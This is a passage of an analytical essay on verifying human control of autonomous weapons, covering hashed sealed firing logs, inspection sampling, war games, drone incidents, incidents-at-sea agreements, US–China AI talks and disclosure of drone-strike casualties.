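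With the invented values λ = 0.1, G = 60, k = 1 and S = 10, cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. To deter it, the monitors must detect at least 44 per cent of attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

They also set a maximum, the security requirement, because inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where a base is weak. Suppose that any inspection that could detect more than 30 per cent of attempts to cheat would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. The minimum of 44 per cent would then be higher than the maximum, and no level of inspection would work. If the maximum were 60 per cent, any detection rate between 44 and 60 per cent would work. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could make the inspections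 as thorough as necessary.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case of inspectors needing more access than a state could safely allow. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors had to search his palaces and question the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence of guilt.

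When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe equipment that used neutron measurements to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

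Coe and Vaynman support their theory with what officials told each other in private, which is better evidence than public speeches. Still, officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons may cite security instead. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that governments have sometimes avoided arguing openly against arms control by claiming that a treaty was unverifiable.

### A weapon that looks the same either way

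Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit battleships because spies could count them, but nobody can count human approvals from a distance. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scientists who want a ban, that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might require only throwing a software switch. If one state did this to its patrol boats, they would look the same as before in another state's satellite images.

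Inspectors could read the software, but armed forces would find that far too intrusive, and Turkey has already refused to share source code. Even a successful inspection would prove little, because A could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, since people can see gun mounts and bomb bays. But about 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up any time soon.

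Software therefore raises the minimum in Coe and Vaynman's model, because inspectors would have to look often and closely. It also lowers the maximum, because the rule about human approval probably sits in the same computer as the target profile. Civilian uses add to the difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. For example, software that helps an armed boat avoid collisions could also help a ferry avoid them.

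Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody can yet verify what an advanced AI model will decide in a crisis. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts from either side can check, but no comparable measurement exists for a model's future behaviour. It is much easier to establish whether a person ordered a particular shot that has already been fired.

### Sealing the record of a shot

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that each state record every attack by an uncrewed weapon and be ready to prove afterwards that a person ordered it, rather than prove in advance that the weapon cannot fire by itself. The state would keep the records, and an international treaty organisation would hold a digital seal for each one.

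The seal is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A state that hands over the hash makes what cryptographers call a commitment, which binds it to the file's contents without revealing them, much like leaving a sealed envelope with a notary.

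If A's boats needed a supervisor's command before each shot, the procedure would go like this:

1. The supervisor sees a contact and presses the firing key. The console saves what was on the screen, a video of the supervisor's hands, the command, and codes that identify the supervisor and the responsible commander.
2. The console adds a long random number to the file.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software both states know, calculates the hash and stamps it with the time of the command.
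4. Immediately after the shot, the console sends the hash and its time stamp to a second glass box on the boat, which has recorded when the gun fired.
5. Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit from time to time and copy the hashes. A keeps the files.
6. Months later, the inspectors ask for the file on one shot, and A hands it over with its random number.
7. The inspectors calculate the hash again. If it matches the one they hold, nobody has altered the file since the glass box sealed it.

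The random number is a standard addition to Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. Without it, B could guess the contents of a very short file by hashing every likely version until one matched.

The two time stamps matter as much as the hash. If the console's stamp is later than the boat's, the command cannot have caused the shot. This test only works if the clocks agree closely. A supervisor may press the key one second before the gun fires, so clocks that are two seconds apart could make a lawful shot look unauthorised or hide an unauthorised one.

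A's actual boats would fail this test because they treat an operator's silence as approval, which leaves no command to record. Gubrud and Altmann want a person "in the loop", so A would have to change its rule before it could use their evidence. They would exempt some defensive systems where people are too slow to react, but perhaps only those that protect a place or vehicle with people in it, so the exemption may not cover A's uncrewed boats.

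The delay is meant to protect A's secrets. Altmann expects the organisation could wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, until the information no longer affects the fighting. That is long enough to protect a patrol's position but may not be long enough to protect a target profile that A still uses. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal only selected details, but an inspector needs an entire sealed file to check its hash. A would therefore have to seal each part separately so that it could reveal the video of the supervisor's hands without revealing the sensor data.

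Altmann also says that an enemy who stole the hashes would learn nothing useful. The hashes would not reveal what the files contain, but a list of them with their times would show how often A's boats fired and when. That could interest a rival who had not been there.

### Inspecting 20 files out of 200

The organisation could ask for files at random, or for a particular file when it has doubts. Random checks deter a state only if they are likely enough to find something. If N is the number of sealed files, m is the number that show an unauthorised engagement and k is the number that the inspectors open, the chance of finding at least one is:

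1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that miss every unauthorised engagement. Suppose A's boats fired 200 times in a year, ten of them without authority. Inspectors who open 20 files have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

| Files opened, out of 200 | 1 unauthorised | 5 unauthorised | 10 unauthorised |
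|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 41% | 66% |
| 40 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten, the inspectors would have to open 51 files. They also learn more about how A's boats fight from each extra file, so the table roughly quantifies the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. If a 44 per cent chance of exposure were the minimum needed to deter A, opening 20 files would be enough to deter it from ten unauthorised engagements but not quite enough for five. However, A would presumably gain less from five, so less monitoring would be needed to deter it.

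Random checks are weakest against a single violation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that testing one in every 1,000 AI chips gives a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. That is reassuring if cheating requires thousands of chips, but a navy might need to break the rule only once, on the first night of a war. Random checks would also do little for the fishing crew, but the crew know which shot hit them, so the organisation could ask A for the file on that shot.

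The inspectors must hold all 200 hashes before they draw their sample, and A must not know which files they will draw. Otherwise A could tidy up those 20 and neglect the rest.

### What a matching hash can hide

The calculation covers only the shots that A recorded. If a technician bypassed the glass boxes for ten more shots, the inspectors would not find them even if they opened all 200 files. They would need other evidence, such as a count of the ammunition, B's radar tracks or the testimony of a fishing crew. The glass box on the boat helps if it can detect the gun firing without a signal from the boat's software. Altmann would add internet searches, observation of manoeuvres and inspections of bases. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann also rely on each state's intelligence services to notice any prohibited activity large enough to be a strategic threat.

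Some violations might show in a weapon's behaviour. Altmann suggests investigating reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control. Neither clue would help much with A's boats, since a slow machine can easily look as if a person is controlling it.

The hash proves that nobody changed the file after sealing, but the file could still be false, because someone else could have used the supervisor's key or fed the console an old video beforehand. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim for evidence that is difficult to forge. If B deceived the boat's sensors, the file would record the false picture, which would still help an inquiry by showing what information the supervisor had.

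Approval without thought is the hardest problem. All 200 files could show the right person pressing the right key on time, even if the supervisor approved everything that appeared. The files cover only the shots that A took, so inspectors would also need sealed records of the refusals to find out whether a supervisor ever says no, and preferably the results of exercises with planted errors. The time between the first warning and the keystroke would also help, because a supervisor who always approves within one second is probably not checking anything.

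Gubrud and Altmann require much more than a keystroke. Under their standard, commanders must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must hold fire if they do not. Inspectors would need to judge whether the picture on the screen was good enough for that, and they might well disagree. If they recognised only half of the unauthorised engagements they examined, the 66 per cent chance above would fall to about 40 per cent.

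### New proposals for logs and inspection

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose much fuller records. Armed forces would register each autonomous system and record every delegation of authority down the chain of command. Before a system acted, its onboard hardware would check the action against the mission's limits and, for some attacks, require clearance from several designated officers. The log would name the officer behind each approval and include a hash of the data. An inquiry into the shot at the fishing boat might then learn who had put five boats under one supervisor, which a recording of the console would not show.

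Some other features deal with problems that the 2013 scheme barely touches. The system would check that the software in use was still the version lawyers had reviewed, and A could cancel the credentials of a boat that B captured. A boat that lost contact would lose its authority to act once it reached the area or time limit in its orders. But each state would keep its own registry, so B would have to trust A's registry or gain access to it. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list a formal threat model and empirical testing among their open questions.

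Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want several states to verify military AI together instead of each checking its own. The states would first agree which parts of a system to share for inspection, such as its code, training data or logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a common pattern for such checks, in which a state makes a claim and grants just enough access for others to confirm it. For example, inspectors might rerun a computing task to see whether it gives the result the state reported. A could similarly let inspectors run the boat's software on the sealed sensor data to see whether it again classed B's turn as an attack. They would do this on A's premises, so the software would not have to leave.

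Nuclear specialists are working on a closely related problem. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to track individual warheads while keeping their details secret. A human's approval is harder to verify because it leaves only a record, while a warhead is a physical object that someone can eventually find.

#### Who would build the box

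Both states have to trust the glass boxes. B may suspect that A built them to give false reports, and A may suspect that a box from anyone else would reveal the positions of A's boats. Such fears have some basis. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other, or each side could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

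That work was about AI chips. Locking would be a poor idea on a warship, because B could disable A's boats by making one processor fail. It would be safer for the box to record the disagreement for inspectors to investigate.

#### Cost, secrecy and politics

Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. Armed forces already record remote attacks routinely, and software for calculating hashes is widely used. This argument is convincing for a patrol boat, but less so for cheap drones that destroy themselves in an attack, which armies buy in large numbers. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station beforehand, so they might not need a recoverable box, but inspectors would still have to keep track of them all. The rule that the records verify would also put A at a military disadvantage, because A's boats would have to hold their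 fire if B jammed the link and no command could get through.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) thinks outside audits of military AI are unlikely, although armed forces may accept being open with their own operators. She warns that too much information about how a system works could help an attacker poison its data or interfere with it. Sharing only a hash of the file avoids most of this danger until somebody has to open the file itself.

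A neutral organisation could open the files and tell B only whether A had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both states would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no spies had joined them. Iraq had good reason to doubt this, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams there.

The political record is discouraging. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Fujimoto and Benz add that decades of negotiation have not produced a verification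 system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because so much biological research has civilian uses, and they expect verification to be harder for military AI.

A treaty can be useful without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But a state would gain little by cheating on those bans, whereas a boat that can fire without waiting for a person might win an encounter.

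### What A and B could do without a treaty

Altmann suggests that states could start before any ban exists by having a trusted intermediary hold the hashes. A and B might agree to deposit a hash of each boat's log with a neutral navy every hour, whether or not anything had happened, so the timing of the deposits would not reveal when the boats had fired. After a shooting, the two states could use hotlines and incident agreements to give a first explanation, which each side could later check against the sealed logs.

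If the logs weren't sealed in advance, whichever state published second could adjust its log to fit the other's, for instance by adding a sensor fault that explained the sudden turn. Once a third party holds the hashes of both logs, neither state can rewrite its log after seeing the other's, and investigators can compare what the two boats did second by second.

A might still refuse to open its file, either to protect a sensor or because it was embarrassed that its veto link had failed again. B's commanders would be tempted to conclude that nobody had approved the shot, as American officials concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons. If A had sealed the parts of the file separately, B could ask for only the supervisor's command and the two time stamps. A would find it much harder to explain refusing that request, because those parts would reveal almost nothing except whether a person had ordered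 the shot.

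## War games and real encounters between states' uncrewed systems

Even if A and B had deposited sealed logs with a neutral navy, their commanders would have to decide how to respond to the shot before anyone opened the logs. War games put officers and officials in a similar position by asking them to respond to an invented crisis. Researchers have used these games to study two features of uncrewed systems that may have opposite effects on escalation. Machines can react to each other faster than people can intervene, and *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a common fear that this will cause "flash wars". But destroying a machine kills no crew, so its owner has less to avenge.

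### A Pacific conflict at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it. Players on every side had autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation.

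Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring or even noticing. Instead, the conflict escalated until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A commander who lets a machine fire by itself is warning the enemy that he may be unable to stop it. The warning works only if the enemy believes it, and B cannot see which setting A's boats are on. If A announced the change, B might dismiss it as a bluff, and A's boats would then be able to fire by themselves without deterring B.

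RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If B's boat slowed down and flashed its lights, a human captain would probably take this as backing off, but A's software would not respond to it unless an engineer had anticipated it.

This was a single game with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether human crews would have escalated less. It also used no real autonomous weapons, so the machines' behaviour depended on the designers' assumptions. It is best taken as evidence that fast machines could widen a conflict, but it does not show how often this would happen.

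### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed plane, a comparison that RAND's game lacked. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams, each playing planning staff at an air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally, and the teams had 30 minutes to write a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

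| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended sending forces to the crash site | 1, but only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. Some joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But most still worried about looking weak, which Lin-Greenberg had not expected.

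Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is hard to attribute to luck. If three of the seven had been inclined to recommend strikes whatever they read, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed-plane group only one time in 35.

The games alone cannot separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the crew's deaths, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, telling some that the pilot had died and others that the pilot had been captured or rescued. Even when the pilot survived, officers chose stronger responses on average than they did for a drone.

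Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

These results suggest that B would react mildly to the loss of its patrol boat. They are less reassuring about the two wounded fishermen, because human casualties changed the mood in RAND's game. Lin-Greenberg's game also ended after one response, so Katunia never hit back. A person was flying the Predator remotely, and players might have reacted differently if an autonomous weapon had done the shooting.

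Restraint after each loss does not guarantee fewer crises overall. Governments may send drones to places where they would not risk a crew, and in another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were readier to shoot at a rival's drones. For example, if crewed patrols had ten hostile encounters a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious clash, there would be one clash every five years on average. If uncrewed patrols had 100 encounters a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, there would be one every two years. According to Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg's later book argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". This gives leaders more ways to respond without going to war, but also more ways to start a confrontation.

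### Games about safety rules, and games with AI players

In a more recent game, experts tested several sets of safety rules for uncrewed systems in a simulated crisis. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), drafted the rules. The participants came from AI companies, governments, armed forces and universities, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, which was set six years in the future. The United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines in the South China Sea, and both it and China had large fleets of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft.

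They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused. Shugart reasons that predictable American machines would remove one source of confusion, and that the US Navy would probably program them that way anyway. The argument is sensible, but it is expert opinion, and the proposal's author had convened the game. His own report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), warns that either side might abandon the rules in a full-blown crisis.

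In several newer games, AI models have played one or both sides. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an off-the-shelf AI system playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. NSI found that the AI kept up coherent and realistic pressure, for example through economic coercion and deniable operations, but was much weaker at representing leaders' psychology and friction inside institutions. Those weaknesses matter here because a government's response to a lost drone depends heavily on whether its leaders feel humiliated.

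*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts chose broadly similar actions, but with significant differences. The models tested were much less capable than today's.

Small changes in a game's design may also alter how aggressively players act. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) suggests that AI players escalate because of the objectives a game gives them rather than a built-in disposition. Its experiment set no goals and let the models write their own moves, whereas an earlier one by Payne set goals and offered a menu of options. The article acknowledges that, with only a few runs of three cases, it cannot show which change mattered. Designers of games for people face the same problem. Lin-Greenberg's teams could propose anything, but the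 officers in his survey had to choose from five responses, the strongest of which was an airstrike on the missile site.

### Three uncrewed craft

Real incidents have the stakes that games lack, but the governments involved control most of the evidence. On 15 December 2016, Chinese sailors in a small boat seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines. The unarmed glider measured water temperature and salinity, and a US Navy survey ship was nearby, preparing to recover it. The Pentagon announced the seizure the next day, called it unlawful, and said the ship had radioed to ask for the glider back.

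China's defence ministry replied that its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days after taking it but did not accept the American account. People had obviously decided to lift the glider out of the water, but neither government publicly said who gave the order.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. Each country published coordinates for the shootdown that supported its claim, and the two locations were only a few miles apart. Iran also displayed wreckage. Neither country accepted the other's account.

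Iran announced that its Revolutionary Guards had fired deliberately after warning the drone. President Trump nevertheless doubted that Iran's leaders had intended the attack, and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" might have done it by mistake. A would have roughly the reverse problem, since it would need to persuade B that its shot was an accident.

The drone cost about $130 million, but Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, which he said "would have made a big, big difference". According to Lin-Greenberg, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise attributes the restraint to the lack of a crew. An Iranian commander said that his forces could also have hit a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose not to. If his account is true, both sides treated crewed and uncrewed aircraft differently.

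The third case had the best evidence. On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The United States said the jets dumped fuel on the drone and one hit its propeller, so its remote operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia said the drone had manoeuvred sharply and lost control, and that its jets never touched it. Two days later the Pentagon released a short video from the drone, which showed a jet releasing fuel as it passed close by, and later a bent propeller blade. The picture cut out around the moment of the collision.

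Russia did not change its account, and its defence minister gave the pilots awards. The video makes the American account much more convincing and leaves little doubt that the pilots meant to harass the drone. It does not show that they meant to hit it, and senior American officers said at the time that they were unsure.

In all three cases the governments disagreed about what had happened, but none of the incidents led to war, so states can show restraint without agreeing on the facts. The lack of casualties probably mattered more, although three cases cannot prove it. In each case people acted against a machine, so none shows how a state would react if another state's machine fired by itself.

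Sealed logs with matching position records could have narrowed the argument over the Global Hawk, if each side trusted the other's navigation equipment. They would have done little to settle the dispute over the glider, which was mainly about whether China had any right to take it.

### Two crews who fired on the wrong aircraft

Air defence crews have worked with highly automated systems for decades, and two of their worst mistakes are unusually well documented. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats. Its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter, and the captain authorised the missiles.

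The Pentagon first said the airliner had been descending towards the ship outside the normal air corridor. The next month, the US Navy published a censored report of its investigation, which found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor. The Aegis combat system had displayed the altitude correctly, but crew members had reported that the airliner was descending. Without the recording, investigators would have had to rely on the memories of people who believed they had been under attack.

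The disclosure was still incomplete. Admiral William Crowe, who had been the most senior American officer at the time, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Iran rejected the claim that the shooting was an excusable mistake and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States expressed deep regret and paid $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

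In March 2003, near the border between Kuwait and Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Horowitz and Kahn cite this and other Patriot accidents as examples of automation bias. According to the findings of Britain's military inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The American crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target and fired.

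The inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew more information, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Britain accepted that the shooting was an accident. As an ally, it had no reason to suspect that the United States had attacked its aircraft on purpose, whereas Iran had plenty of reasons for suspicion in 1988.

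These cases also show the limits of proving that a human was in control. There is no real dispute that people on the Vincennes and in the Patriot battery decided to fire, but those on the Vincennes misreported what their system showed them, and those in the Patriot battery believed a system that was wrong.

### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement works

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships often followed, crowded and sometimes hit each other. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 to make this less dangerous. It does not limit how many ships either side may have or where they may sail on the high seas. It mainly regulates how ships and aircraft behave when they meet:

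- Ships must follow the ordinary rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear of each other. The agreement sets no fixed distance.
- Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Ships use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do.
- Each government gives several days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
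- The two navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

The annual meeting lets naval officers raise complaints in private before a minor collision becomes a public quarrel. Most of the rules concern things the other ship can see, so neither side has to inspect the other's equipment.

According to Shugart's CNAS report, the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the Black Sea in 1988. Agreements like this help states avoid accidents but cannot restrain a state that wants a confrontation. Shugart considers the collision with the MQ-9 a case of a state wanting a confrontation.

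The rules also assume that somebody is aboard. Captains who have to stay "well clear" use their judgement, and a collision would put them in danger too. Software needs a number, or at least a procedure for calculating one. Some maritime rules also require a lookout, which an uncrewed boat cannot provide in the ordinary sense.

### An equivalent for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre describe a possible successor in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would establish rules of the road for autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea. States could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, hold consultations between their armed forces and use a hotline during an incident. They present the agreement as an idea for further study and say it would not have to be legally binding.

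Their main argument for it is that outsiders can observe what an autonomous system does even if they cannot read its code. Suppose A and B agreed that any armed boat within 1,000 metres of another must broadcast a signal before turning towards it. If B's boat turned without signalling, A's radar and radio records would show the breach. A would not need to know whether a person or an algorithm had steered the boat.

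Shugart applies the same reasoning to a wider range of measures. Other states can check an uncrewed system's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons, but they cannot easily check whether it is under remote control or when its software will permit it to fire. He therefore recommends measures such as shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind uncrewed systems' navigation sensors. However, under the proposed agreement, either side could exempt its systems from every measure except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as it wanted. This might make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also make it easy to abandon when it was needed.

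#### Letting the other side shoot first

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a state could act alone by declaring that its autonomous systems will fire only if someone fires on them. If every state followed this rule, no autonomous system would fire first. A had not adopted it. If it had, its boat would not have fired at B's for approaching too fast, and the fishing crew would not have been hurt.

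The main drawback for A is that it would sometimes lose a boat to a real attacker. Losing an uncrewed boat is easier to accept than losing a ship full of sailors, and Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that A's government would face little pressure to retaliate. The rule would be less suitable for a boat guarding a crowded port, because an attacker might get past it and kill people.

Machines could also start a fight by mistake. Suppose each boat has a one in 1,000 chance per encounter of wrongly detecting gunfire. If two such boats met 100 times, the chance of at least one mistaken shot would be:

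1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The other boat would then fire back, as its rule permits. Under a safer rule, a boat that detected gunfire would withdraw and wait for a person to approve any return fire, although it might be destroyed before approval came.

States may also have reasons to break the rules. Horowitz and Scharre draw a comparison with First World War submarines, which could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Shugart notes that in modern naval combat, the side that attacks effectively first often wins. A rule against firing first is therefore much more likely to hold during peacetime patrols than when war seems imminent.

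#### Markings and closed areas

States could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. But a navy could easily put the wrong marking on a boat to deceive a rival, and many systems can switch between modes. The CNAS paper warns that a signal which other states trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. A light meaning "autonomous" might lead a rival to assume that no human was watching when one was.

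Keeping autonomous weapons out of disputed areas would be a simpler way to protect the fishing crews, but a government may fear that withdrawing its boats would weaken its territorial claim. A and B would probably need a clause saying that the closure did not affect who owned the waters. They would also need a way to recall boats that had lost contact and could not receive an order to leave.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

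The United States and China have agreements on military encounters, including a consultation agreement from 1998 and a memorandum on air and maritime safety from 2014, but dangerous incidents have continued. Shugart observed in a 2024 report that China seemed to treat military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour, so the links were least available when relations were worst.

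Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 US and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) initially wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but late that Friday the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

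The two governments' statements closely match in substance, judging by the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both mention the dialogue and the channel, but they differ on terminology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese State Council's English text continued to call it AI.

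More importantly, the statements do not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Officials might treat a shot from an uncrewed boat as an AI incident, or they might leave it to the existing naval channels. If they had not settled this beforehand, they could lose time deciding whom to call.

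Neither the dialogue nor the channel commits the two states to keeping humans in control of weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed at a 2024 meeting that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. That agreement does not cover conventional weapons such as the guns on A's patrol boats.

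## What has been disclosed about autonomous systems used in war

A government that explains a shot over a hotline must decide how much to tell its rival and its own citizens. The longest record of such decisions concerns American drone strikes. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because people fly them remotely and pick the targets. But military AI has revived the same disputes over who chose the target, how many civilians died and who should find out.

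### American drone strikes

The best-known demand for openness is in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010), a study of targeted killings written by the UN's expert on the subject. Alston wanted states to publish their legal basis for such killings, their criteria for choosing whom to kill, their safeguards against mistakes, their procedures for investigating wrongful deaths, and the number of bystanders killed. He accepted that a state might have to hide why it chose a particular target, for instance to protect an informant. But he wrote that a state that disclosed neither its legal reasoning nor its grounds for choosing targets was operating in an "accountability vacuum".

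In March 2010 Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, said that US drone strikes complied with all applicable law and that the procedures for identifying targets were "extremely robust". Raja (2010), in *EXPERT CRITIZES TARGETED KILLINGS, US DRONE ATTACKS*, reports that Alston took this to mean "You've got to trust us". Alston had reason to doubt this assurance, because estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan ranged from about 20, according to anonymous American officials, to many hundreds, and outsiders could not verify any of them.

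In July 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish an annual summary of its strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, with the numbers of combatants and non-combatants killed. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, points out that the summary covered every government agency, including the CIA. The official figures for 2009 to 2016 were about 526 strikes and fewer than 120 civilian casualties. Independent organisations had recorded at least 400 or so civilian casualties, according to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute. The center also found that the government had acknowledged only about a fifth of the 700 or more strikes reported since 2002. Totals without dates and places are hard to check, because nobody can tell which deaths the government and the independent organisations disagree about.

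The Trump administration ignored the 2018 deadline, as Time reported, and revoked the requirement in March 2019. The revoking order, *Executive Order 13862* (Federal Register, 2019), notes that Congress separately requires an annual report on civilian casualties from military operations, which must be public unless the defence secretary certifies that publishing it would threaten national security. That law still applies, but it does not cover the CIA, so whether the public learns about a strike may depend on whether the air force or the CIA carried it out.

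The latest of these reports is the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025. It attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes on Yemen in April of that year. Congress had asked for such reports by 1 May, but this one arrived in August 2026. For each strike, it lists the kinds of evidence assessors used but does not mention whether software helped choose the target.

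The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. The report finds no civilian casualties from the American campaign against suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, although *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) says the campaign killed more than 120 people in 2025. The department leaves out people it believes lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. The same rule could hide mistakes made by targeting software. If software wrongly classed a man as a fighter and nobody corrected it, his death would not be counted as a civilian one.

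### Libya: the Kargu-2

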